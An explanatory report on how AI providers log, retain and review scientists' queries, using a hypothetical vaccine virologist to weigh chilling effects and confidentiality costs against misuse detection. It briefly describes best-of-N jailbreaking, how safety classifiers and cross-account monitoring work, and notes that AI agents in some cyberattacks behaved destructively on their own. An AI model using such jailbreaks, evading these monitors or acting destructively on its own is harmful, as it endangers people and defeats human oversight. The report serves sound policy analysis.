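# Logging Scientists' Queries to AI Tools: Chilling Effects and Confidentiality Costs

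## What AI tools record when a scientist asks a question

Companies that run AI models keep query logs, which record what a user typed and what the tool answered, along with data such as the account and the time. These logs let users return to old conversations and give engineers material for improving later models. Providers also use them to catch misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, run software that looks for people seeking help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

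Scientists have legitimate reasons to ask questions that could also help someone cause harm. A vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus causes disease, and so would someone who wanted to spread one. Her questions may also contain unpublished results or an invention that her company has not yet protected. Logging therefore has drawbacks for research, and people disagree about how serious they are and how much logging improves safety.

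### Chatbots, programming interfaces and biological design tools

What a provider can record depends on how the scientist reaches the model. With a general chatbot, she signs in to an account and types questions on any subject. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the same models and receive answers without the chat window. A drug company might use one to build an assistant for its laboratory staff. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers ChatGPT but excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, for instance through the API, which falls under each customer's contract. The provider also may not know which employee typed an API request. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers,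 therefore recommends that customers attach a stable code for each end user, scrambled to contain no name or email address, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole company.

A biological design tool is a specialised AI model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that these tools carry different dangers from language models. Language models could give more people access to existing knowledge, whereas design tools could raise the limit of what already skilled groups can make. NSCEB (2024), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, makes the same distinction and tells policymakers to consider the user's laboratory skill and intent as well. A query log shows which tool someone used, but a reviewer has to guess their skill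 and intent from the text.

Most of the research on risk concerns chatbots. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a distinct lack of empirical work on the dangers of specialised biological tools. Logging also mostly concerns chatbots and APIs, because developers have often released design tools openly, as Sandbrink noted. A scientist who downloads one can run it on her own computer without sending queries to a provider. This may change if language models become a plain-language front end for design tools, as Sandbrink also expected, because a design request that passes through a chatbot can end up in its log.

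### Dual-use research and the case of a virologist

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or methods somebody could also use to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it by its peaceful purpose and its potential for deliberate misuse. The WHO has a narrower term, dual-use research *of concern*, for work that a person could easily misapply with little or no modification. Many scientists may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential, according to the WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

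AI providers' filters also cover a broader category of research than government rules do, so a scientist can be well within the law and still ask something that a provider handles as sensitive. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research, bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. It does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures, nor purely computational research unless a country, institution or person on a list of concern takes part. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples of dual-use requests, and says that OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level answers without actionable steps.

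Suppose a virologist at a small vaccine company spends a month asking an AI tool about weakening a virus. Some vaccines contain live virus that scientists have weakened so that it prompts immunity without causing the disease. In the first week, she asks why some strains make people less ill than others. Later she describes a change she has made to her own virus, pastes in a table of measurements, and asks why the virus now grows poorly. By the fourth week, she asks how her method differs from those in earlier patents, because the company plans to file its own but has not yet done so.

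She has done nothing improper, but she cannot discuss what makes a virus weaker without discussing what makes it stronger, and software that scans for dangerous biology may well react to that. Anyone who read the whole month's log would also learn most of the invention: the change itself, the evidence that it works, and the argument that it is new. The virologist is hypothetical, but *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a first-person post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes safeguards getting in the way of a legitimate question about vaccine design.

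### From the keyboard to deletion

If the virologist uses ChatGPT, OpenAI already holds her name, contact details and payment information before she types anything. When she sends the question, her browser also sends its IP address, its type and settings, and the date and time. OpenAI collects details of her device and estimates her location. It treats uploaded files as content, just like typed words, so the record includes her table of measurements. If she uses her employer's business account, its administrators can access her conversations, and someone in the IT department might be the first person outside her research to read about the invention.

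A safety classifier comes next. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes it as a smaller, automated AI system that detects when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. It typically produces a score or a category. For API customers, OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model into levels of risk and may hold back the answer while it runs further checks. If the request fails those checks, the user receives no text. On Anthropic's Fable 5 model, a blocked biology request went to a less capable model instead, and Anthropic released Fable 5 knowing that this would happen to many legitimate users. A legitimate query or user that the software flags as possible misuse is called a false positive. The virologist could receive a full answer, a cautious one, a weaker model's answer or nothing, and she could not tell from any of these whether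 a person would read the exchange.

The provider then stores it, sometimes in more than one place. OpenAI's documentation for API customers distinguishes two kinds of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the classifier's outputs. "Application state" is the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. The two can have different deletion rules.

If no check flags a record, it is normally just stored until it is deleted. If a check does flag it, people may read it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer examination or ban the user, who may appeal. OpenAI describes a similar process for biology, with a blocked answer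 first, then automated review, then human review when needed. It says it may also investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police.

Reading the virologist's questions together ought to help her, since any one of them looks worse alone. But a reviewer who clears her this way has probably also read about the invention.

Deletion is the last step, and it has exceptions. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that API data is automatically deleted within about a month by default. Chatbot users can delete a conversation themselves, which removes it from view at once and from storage later. Flagged material is kept longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the classifier's score can be kept for years after the text is deleted, so a false positive may stay on an account when nobody can check what the user asked. Litigation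 can also suspend deletion. OpenAI kept some user data from 2025 in locked storage because of legal obligations from its dispute with the *New York Times*.

### Processing, retention, review and training

Complaints that an AI company "has" a scientist's data can refer to any of five operations:

- processing, in which the model works on the query to produce an answer;
- retention, in which the provider keeps the query log after answering;
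- automated review, in which software scans queries or logs for signs of misuse and no person reads them;
- human review, in which a person reads logged content, usually after software has flagged it;
- training, in which developers use the query to adjust a model.

Processing is the only one of the five that a user cannot avoid, and on her own computer it can happen without the other four. Some of those four can also happen without the others, in ways that matter to her.

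Automated review does not require retention. Zero data retention, or ZDR, is a provider's commitment to approved customers not to store prompts and answers after processing, with limited exceptions. The exception stated in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires the company to report apparent cases. Under ZDR, OpenAI's systems still check every interaction, one at a time. Anthropic's *Covered Models* likewise states that real-time classifiers apply to all traffic under the ZDR option it offers some customers for its Fable models. A company's ZDR agreement would protect the virologist's invention far better than the standard terms do, but the filters could block her questions just as often.

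A company can retain a log without anybody reading it. Under OpenAI's "Private Retention", the company keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Its "Safety Retention" is more intrusive, allowing staff to read content that classifiers have marked as a possible violation. For Anthropic's most capable models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read retained conversations, and that a flag is one of the ways a small group of approved reviewers gains access. The virologist can take less comfort from that default if her work is likely to raise a flag, and the chance is presumably higher in virology than in most fields.

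Human review usually requires a stored copy of the exchange, but someone other than the provider can store it. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) who wants to contest a decision can send OpenAI the relevant exchange from their own systems.

Training on queries is separate from human review. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, even where its staff may read flagged requests. It may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, whether or not anyone reads them. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but as Anthropic explains, the data stays in models the company has already trained.

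ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Anthropic Privacy Policy* that Anthropic can use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training. The purposes include better detection of harmful content. The virologist could choose every privacy setting on offer and still have her conversations used this way if a classifier wrongly flagged them.

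### Questions not asked, secrets exposed

Logging and review could harm scientists in two ways. The first is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful, legitimate activity because they fear being watched, judged or punished. The virologist might learn that reviewers can read flagged chats and decide not to ask why her virus grows poorly. This harm is hard to measure because a question she never typed leaves no record. The second is displacement, in which she takes the question to a colleague, another provider or a model on her own machine. She loses some time or gets a worse answer, but her work doesn't necessarily stop.

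Logging also puts scientists who are not deterred at risk of exposure. If a scientist keeps asking freely, her unfiled patent is stored where reviewers, a court or a thief might reach it. Deterrence partly offsets this risk, because whatever she holds back cannot leak from the logs.

But logs also offer a chance of noticing an attack in preparation. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), cites OpenAI research suggesting that turning biology into a weapon would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months. Finding such an effort requires cross-session detection, the search for misuse across many requests, days or accounts, which depends on some record of earlier requests. Even then, the pattern may not show what a person intended. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 over activity that resembled bioweapons research without knowing whether they meant any harm,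 according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. The virologist's month of persistent, increasingly specific questions about one virus could look much the same.

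## What providers keep, for how long, and who may read it

The contract the virologist works under mostly determines how many of her questions from the past month a provider could still read. The provider might delete them as soon as the model has answered, or keep them on a server for years. Providers publish these terms, but outsiders will find it much harder to check whether they follow them. The newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* pointed out that neither company had published an independent audit of the new monitoring systems they were promising to business customers.

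### OpenAI's API

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The virologist's project takes about a month, so on its last day the logs could still contain nearly all of it.

Application state can last longer than that. An uploaded file, for example, stays until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer has set. If the virologist's software uploads her table of measurements as a file, the table could outlast the log of her questions about it.

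Customers can apply for two stricter settings. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI leaves prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but its features can still store application state. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also leaves them out of the logs, and it turns off the storage of answers in the main text interfaces. OpenAI has to approve the customer for either setting, and the customer is then responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI may still store a ZDR customer's data if the customer uses a feature that ZDR does not cover, such as file storage.

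OpenAI can store a customer's data in Europe, Canada, Japan and several other places, but only if the customer has an approved retention setting. Some laboratories may therefore need this approval to meet their university's rules about where its data goes.

OpenAI can also withdraw the approval for a particular model, but it must notify the customer in writing. It can then apply Private Retention, under which staff normally cannot read the logs. It can apply Safety Retention instead if it considers that reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Staff may then read flagged requests, while the customer's other requests stay under the old terms.

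The written notice would help the virologist's company, which could stop using the model before anyone read about its virus. But the company could not easily predict what would lead to a notice. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed its specific criteria for judging activity unsafe, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The requirement applies even to customers who already had zero data retention (ZDR). The first Covered Models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. On 9 November, Anthropic added the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

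According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the rule lets a ZDR customer turn on retention for a single workspace (a separate area within its account) and keep ZDR in the others. The customer can also stay with older models. If it does neither, its requests to Fable 5 return an error.

Anthropic said it needed the logs because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its examples were state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. None of these examples was biological, and 30 days seems short for detecting biological misuse. If turning biology into a weapon takes repeated questions over weeks or months, as the research cited by NTI suggests, a slow project's early questions would be deleted before its later ones arrived, unless the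 software had already flagged them.

Anthropic loosened its limits on human access within a few months. The June version of its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* barred employees from seeing a conversation unless it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Reviewers' software would also prevent them from exporting, copying or downloading anything. The version rewritten over the summer gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when people may read a conversation, so the harm need not be serious and there may be other grounds. It omits the sentence about copying. The June version let Anthropic keep data past 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or if the law required it. In the newer version, a flag from the automated systems is enough.

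The edits left other safeguards in place, including a log of each time a reviewer opens a conversation, which reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do. But the virologist lost more written protection than most customers did, because her questions are fairly likely to be flagged and unlikely to be part of a real investigation.

Anthropic wrote these limits for organisations that had ZDR and lost it for these models, and it states that most of the document does not apply to anyone else. A scientist with a personal account therefore could not cite the document to object if staff browsed their chats, though this doesn't mean that staff do so.

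### How customers reacted

By 10 June, Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reported that Microsoft told employees to use its own alternatives. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* states that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number.

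The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on abstract reasoning puzzles, is the case most like a scientist's. It keeps some puzzles private because a model that had already seen them would not be reasoning its way to the answers, so it requires zero data retention from every provider it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 and said it would run them if it could avoid handing over the questions. The foundation was protecting its data and had no obvious reason to fear being accused of misuse, so its refusal is evidence of a confidentiality cost but provides little evidence about chilling effects.

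Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that the rule was "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but said it was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Around the same time, OpenAI promised that approved businesses could keep zero data retention on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across requests without showing staff the text. The *Wall Street Journal* interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

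Anthropic then partly relaxed its retention requirement. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, it acknowledged that many customers found retention difficult, especially in regulated industries, and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that can store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR until they move to that system. Anthropic limits this temporary option to an organisation's own internal business applications and may change or withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. It contacts eligible organisations, but others can use a form to ask for consideration.

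The 30-day retention rule is still the default for Mythos and Fable 5.1, and an organisation needs Anthropic's agreement to be exempt. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is therefore misleading.

### What happens to flagged conversations

When Anthropic's software flags a conversation as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the software's score for up to seven. Both limits are much longer than its ordinary retention periods, and both are the same for personal and business customers.

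Under its current terms, Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). It also keeps these customers' safety classifier results to enforce its rules. ZDR at Anthropic therefore protects a virologist less than an accountant, because a virologist's questions are more likely to look like preparation for an attack.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps flagged images of suspected child abuse but not flagged text, and it has to notify the customer before it imposes Safety Retention. Anthropic, by contrast, can keep the exchange that raised the flag. Both companies make exceptions for legal duties, including court orders.

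### Personal accounts, team plans and campus licences

Zero data retention (ZDR) is mainly for customers who connect their own software to a model. Axios reported that OpenAI does not offer it on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic excludes its personal plans and the chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, only qualified Enterprise accounts can get ZDR for its programming tool, Claude Code, and Anthropic has to enable it separately.

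On a personal Claude plan, a conversation normally stays until the user deletes it, and Anthropic then removes it from its storage within 30 days. If the user has agreed to training, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to five years under the changes described in its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025). It stores them in a "de-identified" form, which protects a virologist's name much better than her invention, because someone could read about the change to her virus and the accompanying measurements without knowing who had typed them.

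Feedback has a separate retention rule. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. The rule also applies to business customers.

Since August 2026, the most obvious choice for an ordinary academic group has been the plan described in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026). The head of a research group at a university or non-profit institute can get up to 25 seats, and standard seats are free for a year. Anthropic intends the plan for small groups whose institutions have no campus agreement. It comes under business terms, so Anthropic does not train on the group's conversations by default.

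On the plan's sales page, Anthropic tells scientists that their unpublished findings, grant drafts and datasets "stay private". This statement answers a question about training and seems to mean that Anthropic will not train on the data. Anthropic can still keep or review some of it under the exceptions for flagged conversations. The page also says that administrators can configure data retention for their team. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, which states that the feature is available to Enterprise customers.

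A busy scientist could easily miss the difference between training and retention. When the University of Rhode Island told its researchers about the offer, it passed on Anthropic's promise about training but did not mention retention.

A campus licence for Claude Enterprise gives the university more control, but the default is to keep everything indefinitely. An administrator can set a shorter period, with a minimum of 30 days. Anthropic counts that period from the last activity, and opening an old conversation restarts the count. Conversations inside a project, a shared folder for related work, follow the project's retention period. If the university has set a period for chats but not for projects, any questions a scientist files in a project will stay there indefinitely.

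Records of local sessions can be kept even longer. Through Anthropic's Compliance API, an organisation can obtain transcripts of sessions that ran on its members' own machines in apps such as Claude Code. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set its own limit.

### Who holds the log

Many universities and companies reach a model through another firm, and the company that made the model may not be the one that stores the log. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, according to Anthropic. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator can switch on Fable 5, but Microsoft warns that for models that require retention, the model provider controls how the data is stored and processed, and the data may leave the organisation's geographic area. For this model, a university's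 agreement with Microsoft does not protect everything a scientist types into Copilot, though she might reasonably assume it does.

Google's main privacy policy covers the whole company, so Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) left it out of their study, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, and collected Google's AI-specific documents, such as the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub. A scientist who wants to know what happens to a Gemini chat also has to start with those documents, and a separate contract may apply if she uses a work account.

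Few people are likely to read these terms carefully. Tao and colleagues collected the major providers' privacy policies up to August 2025 and found them highly vague, written at a college reading level, and about 54% longer than those for traditional software. They also counted 3,463 sentence-level edits between successive versions. A laboratory that checks the terms when a project begins may well finish it under different ones, as Anthropic's zero-data-retention customers found in June.

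### Hosted biological design tools

A scientist using a hosted biological design tool submits a molecule through a website, and the operator's computers run the computation. AlphaFold Server, for example, is a free service from Google DeepMind that predicts protein structures from their sequences. The user types no questions, but a sequence can reveal more than a conversation would. If the virologist submits the altered protein from her vaccine strain, she gives the operator the central part of her invention in a form that needs no interpretation.

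The biology tool's operator sets, in its own terms, how long it keeps the sequence and who may look at it. An agreement with a chatbot provider does not limit this, even if the scientist reaches the tool through the chatbot. This matters more as providers connect chatbots to such tools. Anthropic promotes its plan for scientists partly by citing its connections to research databases and platforms. But its ZDR terms exclude both data that outside tools process and the connector that links Claude to many of those tools. OpenAI similarly warns that data sent to outside services falls under those services' retention policies.

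A company could have a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with its AI provider and still leave its most valuable sequences on a third party's server. Running an openly released tool locally avoids this, if the laboratory has a suitable computer and someone who can set it up.

### Terms by type of user

The table uses one typical product for each kind of user. The entries for flagged conversations are maximum periods.

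| User and product | What the provider keeps | How long | Who may read it | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual academic, personal Claude plan | Chats, uploads, safety scores | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training; 2 years if flagged | Safety reviewers, mainly after a flag | Can refuse training; cannot get ZDR |
| Academic laboratory, free Claude Team plan | Chats, uploads, safety scores | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; 2 years if flagged | Safety reviewers, mainly after a flag | Training off by default; no ZDR in the chat window |
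| University licence, Claude Enterprise | Chats, projects, safety scores | Indefinitely, unless the university sets a period of 30 days or more; 2 years if flagged | University administrators; safety reviewers, mainly after a flag | The university sets the period; scientists can delete their own chats |
| Small company, OpenAI's API on standard terms | Prompts, answers, classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions; uploaded files until deletion | Safety reviewers, mainly after a flag | Training off by default; can apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR |
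| Large company, OpenAI's API with ZDR | No text from eligible features; flagged images of suspected child abuse | As long as legal duties require for those images | Reviewers for those images; staff may read flagged text if OpenAI imposes Safety Retention | Has already opted out of most storage |
| Large company, Anthropic's API with ZDR | Classifier results; flagged prompts and answers | 2 years if flagged; 30 days for everything on Covered Models without an exemption | Safety reviewers, mainly after a flag | Can stay with older models or seek an exemption |
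| Any user, hosted biology tool | The submitted sequence, at least while the job runs | Depends on the operator's terms | Depends on the operator's terms | Can sometimes run a copy locally |

### What an ordinary laboratory can get

The strongest protections are mostly unavailable to ordinary academic laboratories. A group on the free Team plan cannot have ZDR in the chat window and probably cannot set a retention period either. A group on a campus licence depends on its university's administrators, who may never have changed the default.

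A laboratory can apply for ZDR on the API, and Anthropic does not publish a minimum size, but it considers each organisation separately through its sales team. A group of six biologists lacks the lawyers and the large contract that a bank can bring to that negotiation. The temporary ZDR option for Fable also seems to be aimed at large firms. Anthropic designed the option's replacement with more than 100 customers in finance, healthcare, manufacturing, telecoms, law, retail and the public sector. It spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and did not list universities among the industries it worked with.

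Verified access gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity, institution or purpose has been checked. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. This may get a virologist fuller answers, but OpenAI also knows more about her when it receives her questions.

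A small group can still delete sensitive conversations by hand, and Anthropic then keeps unflagged ones for no more than about another 30 days. The group can also use the API for its most sensitive work, since Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and answers automatically within 30 days. The free plan includes a monthly API credit of $20 for each standard seat. Neither step helps with a conversation that the software has flagged.

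The virologist has fewer options than her academic colleagues because she works for a company, and Anthropic offers the free plan only to universities and non-profit institutes. Her employer can buy an ordinary Team plan, which, like the free plan, lacks ZDR in the chat window, or pay for the API and ask for ZDR. If Anthropic agrees, it won't keep most of her questions after the model has answered them, but questions about what makes her virus grow could still be kept for two years.

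## What monitoring finds and whom it flags by mistake

Providers keep the virologist's questions partly because a single request often reveals little about a person's intent. She and an attacker might both ask why a virus grows poorly in the laboratory. Whether the logs are worth keeping depends on what the monitoring catches and how often it flags the wrong person.

### Patterns across requests and accounts

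Software that checks each request alone and then deletes it can't connect a new attempt to an earlier failed one, and the problem gets worse when someone spreads the work over several accounts. Anthropic based its 30-day rule on this limitation. OpenAI also accepts that checking requests one at a time misses some threats, such as people who keep testing the safeguards, coordinate between accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. OpenAI's agreement makes the argument more credible than it would be from Anthropic alone, because OpenAI was promising customers zero data retention (ZDR) at the time.

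Some evidence also suggests that repeated attempts help attackers. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found from developers' own test results that attackers given ten tries got past a model's defences about half the time. Those tests covered "prompt injection", in which someone feeds a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards, and were not specific to biology. But software that records failed attempts might stop an account before the tenth.

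Stored history can also protect the scientist. Anthropic reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it finds this misuse hard to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour. If a thief used the virologist's password, a sudden change in her working hours or subject might reveal the theft, but software could detect that change only if it had a record of what she normally does.

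OpenAI adds that context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse, so storing a longer history might also reduce false positives. But neither company's announcement compares error rates with and without stored history.

Cross-session detection is therefore a strong reason to keep some information from earlier sessions, but a weaker reason to keep the full text where the provider's staff can read it. Both companies are now building systems that avoid doing so.

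### What providers report having caught

Most of the detections that providers describe publicly involve hacking, fraud and similar abuse. OpenAI has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to Dataconomy. SC Media reports that OpenAI has banned accounts belonging to threat groups, including state-sponsored ones. When Anthropic explained its retention rule in September 2026, it cited "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse in the previous few months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. In some of those attacks, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, behaved destructively on their own.

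Anthropic gave no biological example there, although the monitoring system it was announcing also looks for attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. In the clearest biological cases, Anthropic cut off users in 2026 without knowing whether they meant harm. These cases show that monitoring can find worrying activity, but not that it prevented attacks.

Anthropic bases its argument for strict biology safeguards on what could happen. Its own tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help, and it cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment is evidence that dangerous actors exist, but not that they have used Claude.

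The lack of confirmed biological cases could mean that very few people try, that the software misses them, or that companies and governments keep the serious cases secret. Cyberattacks are also easier to confirm, because a victim usually has damaged systems or missing data to compare with the provider's records. If a provider stops a biological project at the questioning stage, there may be no evidence outside the log of what the person was planning.

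It is also unclear how many of the reported detections required stored conversations. Investigators need some kind of record to link the accounts in a network and break it up, but payment details, internet addresses and login times can link accounts without any chat text. According to SC Media, OpenAI considers repeat behaviour when it enforces its rules, and a count of earlier violations might be enough for that. Investigators would more often need the chat text to work out what a group was trying to do.

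Bengio and colleagues concluded that monitoring can identify and prevent some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations. They also found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because models and attacks change so quickly. For cyber misuse, providers can cite groups that have been disrupted, although outsiders cannot tell how much the logs contributed. For biology, logging is still justified mostly as a precaution against a rare event.

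### Why most flags can be wrong

Rare events cause a statistical problem for any monitoring system. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are planning serious misuse. Its software flags 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but most people would call software with those error rates very accurate.

The software flags 9 of the 10 misusers. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990 users. The share of flags that are correct is:

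(10 × 0.9) ÷ (10 × 0.9 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the people it flags are therefore innocent, even though it clears 99.9% of innocent users. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time, and any fractions of a person in it are averages.

| Assumptions | Misusers flagged | Legitimate users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
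| Software catches every misuser | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Better classifier: 85% fewer false positives | 9 | 150 | 6% |
| Second review: keeps 90% of correct flags, dismisses 95% of false ones | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Better classifier and second review | 8.1 | 7.5 | 52% |
| 1,000 misusers instead of 10 | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Reducing false positives greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, while catching the last misuser barely changes it. For half of the flags to be correct without a second review, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 legitimate users.

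The second review improves the result more than the better classifier does, but it also misses one more misuser in ten. The review works only if the reviewer has information the first classifier lacked, such as the surrounding conversation. A second check based on the same alarming words would mostly repeat the first classifier's mistakes.

If people do the second review, they have to open about 1,000 legitimate conversations to dismiss 950 of them. Anthropic values human reviewers for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Being cleared matters to a scientist who might otherwise lose her account, but by then the reviewer has read her work. A better classifier avoids this because nobody needs to open the conversations it doesn't flag.

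The last row of the table helps explain why monitoring may work better for cyber misuse than for biology. Fraud and hacking are presumably much more common than attempts to build a biological weapon, so the same software's flags would be correct far more often.

Flagging may still be worthwhile even though only about 1% of flags are correct. A small team could read the 1,009 flagged conversations, and finding nine planned attacks could save many lives. But a flag this unreliable is a much better reason to look more closely than to ban someone or call the police.

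#### Who receives the false flags

The example spreads errors evenly over all users, which real software would not do. If 2,000 of the million users work on dangerous microbes and receive half of the false flags, the software would wrongly flag one in four of them, compared with about one in 2,000 of everyone else. The provider could still report an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Classifiers usually judge individual requests, and one scientist may send hundreds. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a wrongful refusal rate of about 0.5% of queries for Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic filtering system. At that rate, if errors were random, a person who sent 100 requests would have about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The chance would probably be higher than that for a virologist and lower for a historian.

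### Biology questions on Fable 5

The best available figures on how such errors affect biology users come from Anthropic's Fable 5. At launch, its safeguards sent almost all biology queries to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded in the announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release of Fable 5 by weeks or months. Using the broad version let programmers, lawyers and others have the model sooner, but most of the disruption fell on people with biology questions. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task. Users often joked about the blocking.

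On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related "fallbacks", its term for these switches, by about 85% in its testing. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

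The August change mostly helped with everyday questions, such as what a blood test means or how a cell works. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which was then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gave live vaccines as one example of why biology is hard to police, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The virologist's project is almost exactly like this, so the change probably helped her very little.

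When Anthropic expanded its support for scientists that month, it told biology and chemistry research groups on its discounted plan that they too would still be limited to its Opus models for now.

#### What the 85% figure measures

In August, Anthropic said biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85% across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, describes the 85% as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under this narrower description, professional biologists could have seen no improvement.

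Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier reacts to content outside the restricted area. A legitimate virology question is inside that area, so when the classifier blocks it, the system is working as Anthropic intended. From the virologist's point of view, the software has still treated a lawful question as possible misuse.

Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still "generally" react to harmful and dual-use content, but it published no rate of missed misuse with the announcement. A provider can reduce false positives by making its software more accurate or by allowing more uses, and a single percentage doesn't show which happened. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code and attributed part of the fall to a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Because that part came from a policy change,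 it is little evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

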